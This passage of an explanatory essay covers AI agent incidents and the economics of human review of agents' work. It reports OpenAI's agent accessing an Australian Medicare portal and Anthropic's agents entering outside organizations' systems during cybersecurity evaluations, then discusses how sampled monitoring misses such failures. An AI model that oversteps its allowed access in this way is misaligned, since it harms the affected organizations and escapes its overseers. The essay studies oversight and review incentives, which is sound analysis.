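OpenAI discovered the access to the Medicare portal during a wider review that it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access, then waited another 30 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency passed the report to Australia's cyber intelligence service five days later, on September 15, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

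Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's email to the agency went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, so the delay apparently did little harm, but an equally long delay after a more damaging failure could do a great deal.

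#### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted the company to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected anything.

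The company stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the search. It promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better investigation tools and stricter checks on the outside firms that help run the tests.

The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. If people had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and about a 26% chance if they had read 5%. Anthropic searched all the relevant records once it knew what to look for, and found the incidents within two days. Complete records can therefore partly make up for the weakness of sampling, but only after someone has discovered the first failure.

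These delays probably understate how long such failures stay hidden, because a list of known incidents leaves out failures nobody has noticed yet, and those already found tend to be the ones that surfaced quickly. If damage an agent caused in June 2026 takes two years to discover, it won't appear on any list until 2028.

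## When does a firm drop more review than is good for others?

A firm that weighs only its own costs and losses may skip checks that would be worthwhile if it also counted those of others, just as an employee who weighs only their own effort and pay may skip checks that the firm would want. The organizations whose systems OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered in 2026 had no say in how closely anyone watched those agents.

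### Workers who check less than their employer wants

In one example of the delegation model by Huang and colleagues, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

Suppose doing the task takes 1 unit of effort, and a full check also takes 1 unit and catches two-thirds of the AI's errors. With the illustration's other figures, a perfectly rational worker approves everything unread once the AI's error rate falls below about 5.3%, but the employer would want at least a brief check until the rate fell below about 0.8%.

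A better AI can even leave the employer worse off. In the same illustration, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A worker who can't check the AI's output does the task alone, because delegating it would save 1 unit of effort but lose 1.4 units through extra failures. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker's loss from those failures falls to 0.7 units, so the worker delegates. The employer then loses 1.3 units from the extra failures and gains 0.3 from the saved effort. This loss disappears once the AI succeeds at about 74% of tasks, whereas the problem of skipped checks persists at much lower error rates.

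Huang and colleagues also apply their model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician got 17 cases fully correct alone and 15 with AI, and spent about a third less time per case with AI. A difference of two cases proves little, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way of fitting the model to data, not as a test of it.

An employer can narrow the gap by rewarding checks it can observe. In the model, this makes workers check under a wider range of conditions. But a firm can most easily observe how long a pull request stays open on screen or how many comments the reviewer leaves, and a reviewer can raise both without reading closely. The firm can measure attention better by planting errors, but paying for that attention may cost more than the checks are worth to it.

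### A loss larger than the firm

A firm may want too little review even if its reviewers do exactly what it asks. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Since they can't lose more than they own, they have too little reason to prevent the harm, even if courts always hold them liable.

The subscription firm's $500 million disaster, which would occur in one task in 10 million, is such a case. The expected loss is $50 per task, so reviewers who catch 60% of disasters prevent $30 of loss. But if the firm owns only $100 million, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 per task and the same review is worth $6 to it. The table shows how this changes with the firm's wealth. These figures are invented and again leave out ordinary errors.

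| What the firm can lose | Its expected loss per task | Value of review to the firm | Net value of a $20 review to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 | $3 | −$17 |
| $100 million | $10 | $6 | −$14 |
| $333 million | $33 | $20 | $0 |
| $500 million or more | $50 | $30 | +$10 |

The $100 million firm gains $140,000 a day by ending review, while everyone else loses $240,000 a day in expected harm. The firm would end review even if its reviewers were better, because a reviewer who caught every disaster would save it only $10 per task.

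Even a rich firm can reach the same decision if it expects to escape some of the blame. If victims could trace only half of such disasters to the firm, review would be worth $15 per task to it, less than the $20 it costs. Review is worth its cost to the firm only if the firm bears at least two-thirds of the expected harm.

The firm's interests conflict with everyone else's only if reviewers catch more than 40% of disasters, and nobody has measured whether they do. If they catch fewer, the firm is not wrong to drop the $20 review.

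### When firms bear only part of the harm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a similar argument into a model of the whole economy. Each firm that uses agents chooses how much effort v to put into checking, at a cost κ(v) that rises ever faster with effort. It increases its effort until

κ′(v) = ϑ × (1 − τ) × L × s′(V).

The left side is the cost of a little more checking. On the right, ϑ is the share of the harm that the firm bears, τ measures how closely agents' work matches what people want, and L is the amount of work agents do. V is the total checking effort of all firms, and s′(V) is how much a little more effort raises the share of agents' work that is reliably checked.

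A firm would make the best choice for society if ϑ were 1. At any lower value firms check too little, and at zero they don't check at all. For the $100 million firm facing a $500 million disaster, ϑ is 0.2. If the cost of checking rose with the square of effort, and each unit of effort were equally useful, the firm would put in a fifth of the effort that is best for society. The subscription firm stops reviewing completely only because it has to choose between a $20 review and none.

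As agents improve, 1 − τ shrinks for both the firm and society, so a firm that reviews less isn't necessarily neglecting others.

In the model, one firm's checking also helps other firms because it creates tools, precedents and shared knowledge about safety. This benefit probably comes more from a published security test than from a person reading one change to a refund rule. But the argument about unpaid harm doesn't depend on it.

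Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow because they assume that automation gets cheaper faster than checking does. In their model, people can afford to check a task only if

w × t / S < B,

where w is the wage, t is how long it takes for a mistake to show, S is the stock of human experience, and B is the budget for checking. Computing power makes agents cheaper, while people who do less routine work gain less experience, so S falls and checking gets more expensive. Legal liability can raise B.

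These are assumptions. The model takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and it assumes that better agents don't lead people to do more routine work. Catalini and colleagues only sketch the part about firms that bear a fraction of the harm, and they plan to treat it fully in a later version. They don't test it on data about firms' review decisions.

Software can check work too, so the cost of checking may fall along with the cost of automation. Catalini and colleagues allow for this, but they assume that an AI reviewer shares so many blind spots with the agent that the apparent saving creates false confidence. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that they call AI review a "tempting shortcut." Studies of AI models' shared mistakes support trusting AI review somewhat less for this reason, but they don't establish that the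 problem is as large as Catalini and colleagues assume.

Suppose a $2 automated check would catch a third of the subscription firm's disasters. The check would be worth about $3.33 per task to the $100 million firm, so the firm would buy it without outside pressure. Human reviewers who then caught 60% of the remaining disasters would prevent $20 of loss per task, which is exactly what they cost, so dropping them would no longer harm society on balance. If the check missed every disaster because it shared the agent's misunderstanding, the original conflict between the firm's interest and society's would remain, and the firm might not know it.

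### Rivals and customers

Competition can make a firm drop review even if the firm would bear all the harm that review prevents. Suppose a rival releases its changes a day sooner by skipping review, and the subscription firm loses $15 in profit to that rival for each task it holds back for review. This raises the firm's cost of review from $20 to $35 per task, which is more than the $30 of harm that review prevents. But most of the $15 is not a cost to society, because the rival earns it. Each firm might be willing to keep review if the others did, but not if it would be the only one.

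Catalini and colleagues describe the same trap among countries competing over AI, where a country that slows down for safety falls behind those that don't. Murray reports that they also think competitive pressure leads some companies to use AI systems before people have fully checked them.

Customers can give a firm a reason to keep review if they are the ones at risk. At the $100 million firm, review prevents $24 of harm to others per task and costs the firm $14 more than the firm gains from it. If all the potential victims were customers, both they and the firm would gain if they paid between $14 and $24 more per task for a reviewed service. This can't happen if the victims are strangers, or if customers can't tell whether anyone reviews the changes.

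Bauer argues that AI makes such judgments harder, because a client can't tell from polished work whether the provider could have caught the AI's mistakes. He cites Galdin and Silbert (2025), who found that after language models arrived, written applications on an online labor market almost stopped predicting who would complete a job successfully. That evidence concerns job applications, but a statement that "a person reviews every change" is just as easy to write. If customers can't distinguish a careful provider from a careless one, they won't pay more for the careful one.

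Reputation works best where failures are frequent and visible, or where large customers can inspect a supplier's practices. It helps less with a disaster that would bankrupt the firm. Future profits from a good reputation are part of what the firm owns, so if the $100 million already includes them, the firm has nothing further to lose.

### Making the firm pay

Liability gives a firm a reason to check effectively if the firm must pay for harm whether or not it was careless. A reviewer's signature does not reduce harm by itself, so such a firm has no reason to pay for one. If the firm instead owes damages only when it was careless, a record of human approval may help its defense, so it has a reason to collect signatures even if the reviewers read nothing.

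Under either rule, a firm can lose no more than it owns. Raising the subscription firm's legal liability from $100 million to $500 million would have no effect if the firm still had only $100 million. Making the reviewer personally liable would do even less, because a reviewer with $200,000 in savings would face an expected loss of two cents per task. The fear of losing a job or a professional license might matter more.

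Liability also fails when each victim's loss is too small to claim. Few customers would sue over a refund that was $2 short.

A firm can promise in a contract to pay for its errors, which also helps customers recognize a careful provider. But Bauer points out that if a client can prove the provider's fault only half the time, the promised payment must be twice the loss to cover the client on average. British and American courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the loss, treating it as a penalty. Bauer examined ten combinations of occupation and legal setting, British or American, and estimates that a contract could provide full cover in only two, software development and auditing in Britain. In British radiology and legal research, the obstacle was the provider's limited ability to pay. These estimates, like his figures for reviewers' skill, are only illustrations, and he runs a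 compliance firm.

Where contracts can't solve the problem, Bauer suggests that providers make fault easier to prove, with better logs, audit trails and agreed standards for accepting work. He also distinguishes between showing that a provider's staff can catch errors and maintaining their ability to do so. Liability may help with showing it, but the firm still has to pay for the practice its reviewers need.

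### What an insurer can see

Compulsory insurance could make a firm account for losses larger than it could pay from its own assets. Suppose the subscription firm has to insure against the full $500 million. A premium that just covers the expected loss would be $50 per task without review and $20 with it. Review would cost $20 per task and save $30 in premiums, so the firm would keep its reviewers. If a task earned less than the $40 combined cost of review and insurance, the firm would stop giving it to agents. That is reasonable because $40 is the task's full cost, including the expected loss.

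The insurance has to be compulsory, as Shavell's argument implies, because the firm wouldn't choose to pay $50 per task for a policy that relieves it of only $10 of expected loss.

The premium also has to depend on how well the reviewers work. If the insurer charges every firm the same, review saves the firm nothing, and insurance removes even the $6 incentive it had before. If the insurer offers a discount for written proof that a person approved each change, firms can earn it without catching errors. To reward detection, the insurer would have to audit a sample of changes or plant errors to test the reviewers.

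Unlike a single firm, though, an insurer can pool evidence. An insurer that covered 100 firms like the subscription firm would see as many disasters in about 13 months as the firm alone would see in 110 years, enough to judge how well reviewers catch them.

However, insurers can't spread the risk if all 100 firms use the same faulty model and fail together, since the claims could then reach $50 billion. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for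 generative AI in January 2026.

The fact that insurers are allowed to exclude a loss doesn't show how many policies exclude it. But if a firm's policy does, the firm again stands to lose only what it owns, and its insurer has no reason to ask how it reviews its agents' work.

### A legal duty to review

A government can also require review and punish firms that skip it before any disaster occurs. The $100 million firm gains $14 per task by dropping review. If inspectors examined one task in 1,000, a fine of $14,000 for each unreviewed task they found would cancel that gain. The firm could pay such fines, but it couldn't pay damages of $500 million. But inspectors who look only for a recorded approval will find one even if the reviewer approved the change in three seconds.

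Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

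These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. They usually would not apply to a coding agent that changes the subscription firm's billing software.

Competence, authority and a working stop button make effective review possible, but they don't show that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, it requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger safeguard than confirmation by one person, provided the second person doesn't simply trust the first. A regulator could test this by planting false matches and counting how many both people confirm.

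### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon appeared to restore human review after its shopping website had several outages in early March 2026. One lasted about six hours and stopped customers from checking out. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools "false." *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also specifically denied requiring senior approval. By Amazon's account, only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

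Internal documents complicate Amazon's account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

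NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before release. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The evidence is therefore stronger that Amazon temporarily tightened review for critical systems than that it set a special rule for AI-assisted work.

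None of these reports shows whether the extra reviewers caught more errors. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, or might have approved the change because it matched the wiki. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval broken because people are too inconsistent.

Amazon also had a strong reason to act, since it loses sales whenever customers can't check out. Its response is some evidence that a firm will pay for more review when failures are sudden, visible and expensive for the firm itself. A firm would be under much less pressure to add review if a fault exposed customers' data unnoticed while the checkout kept working.
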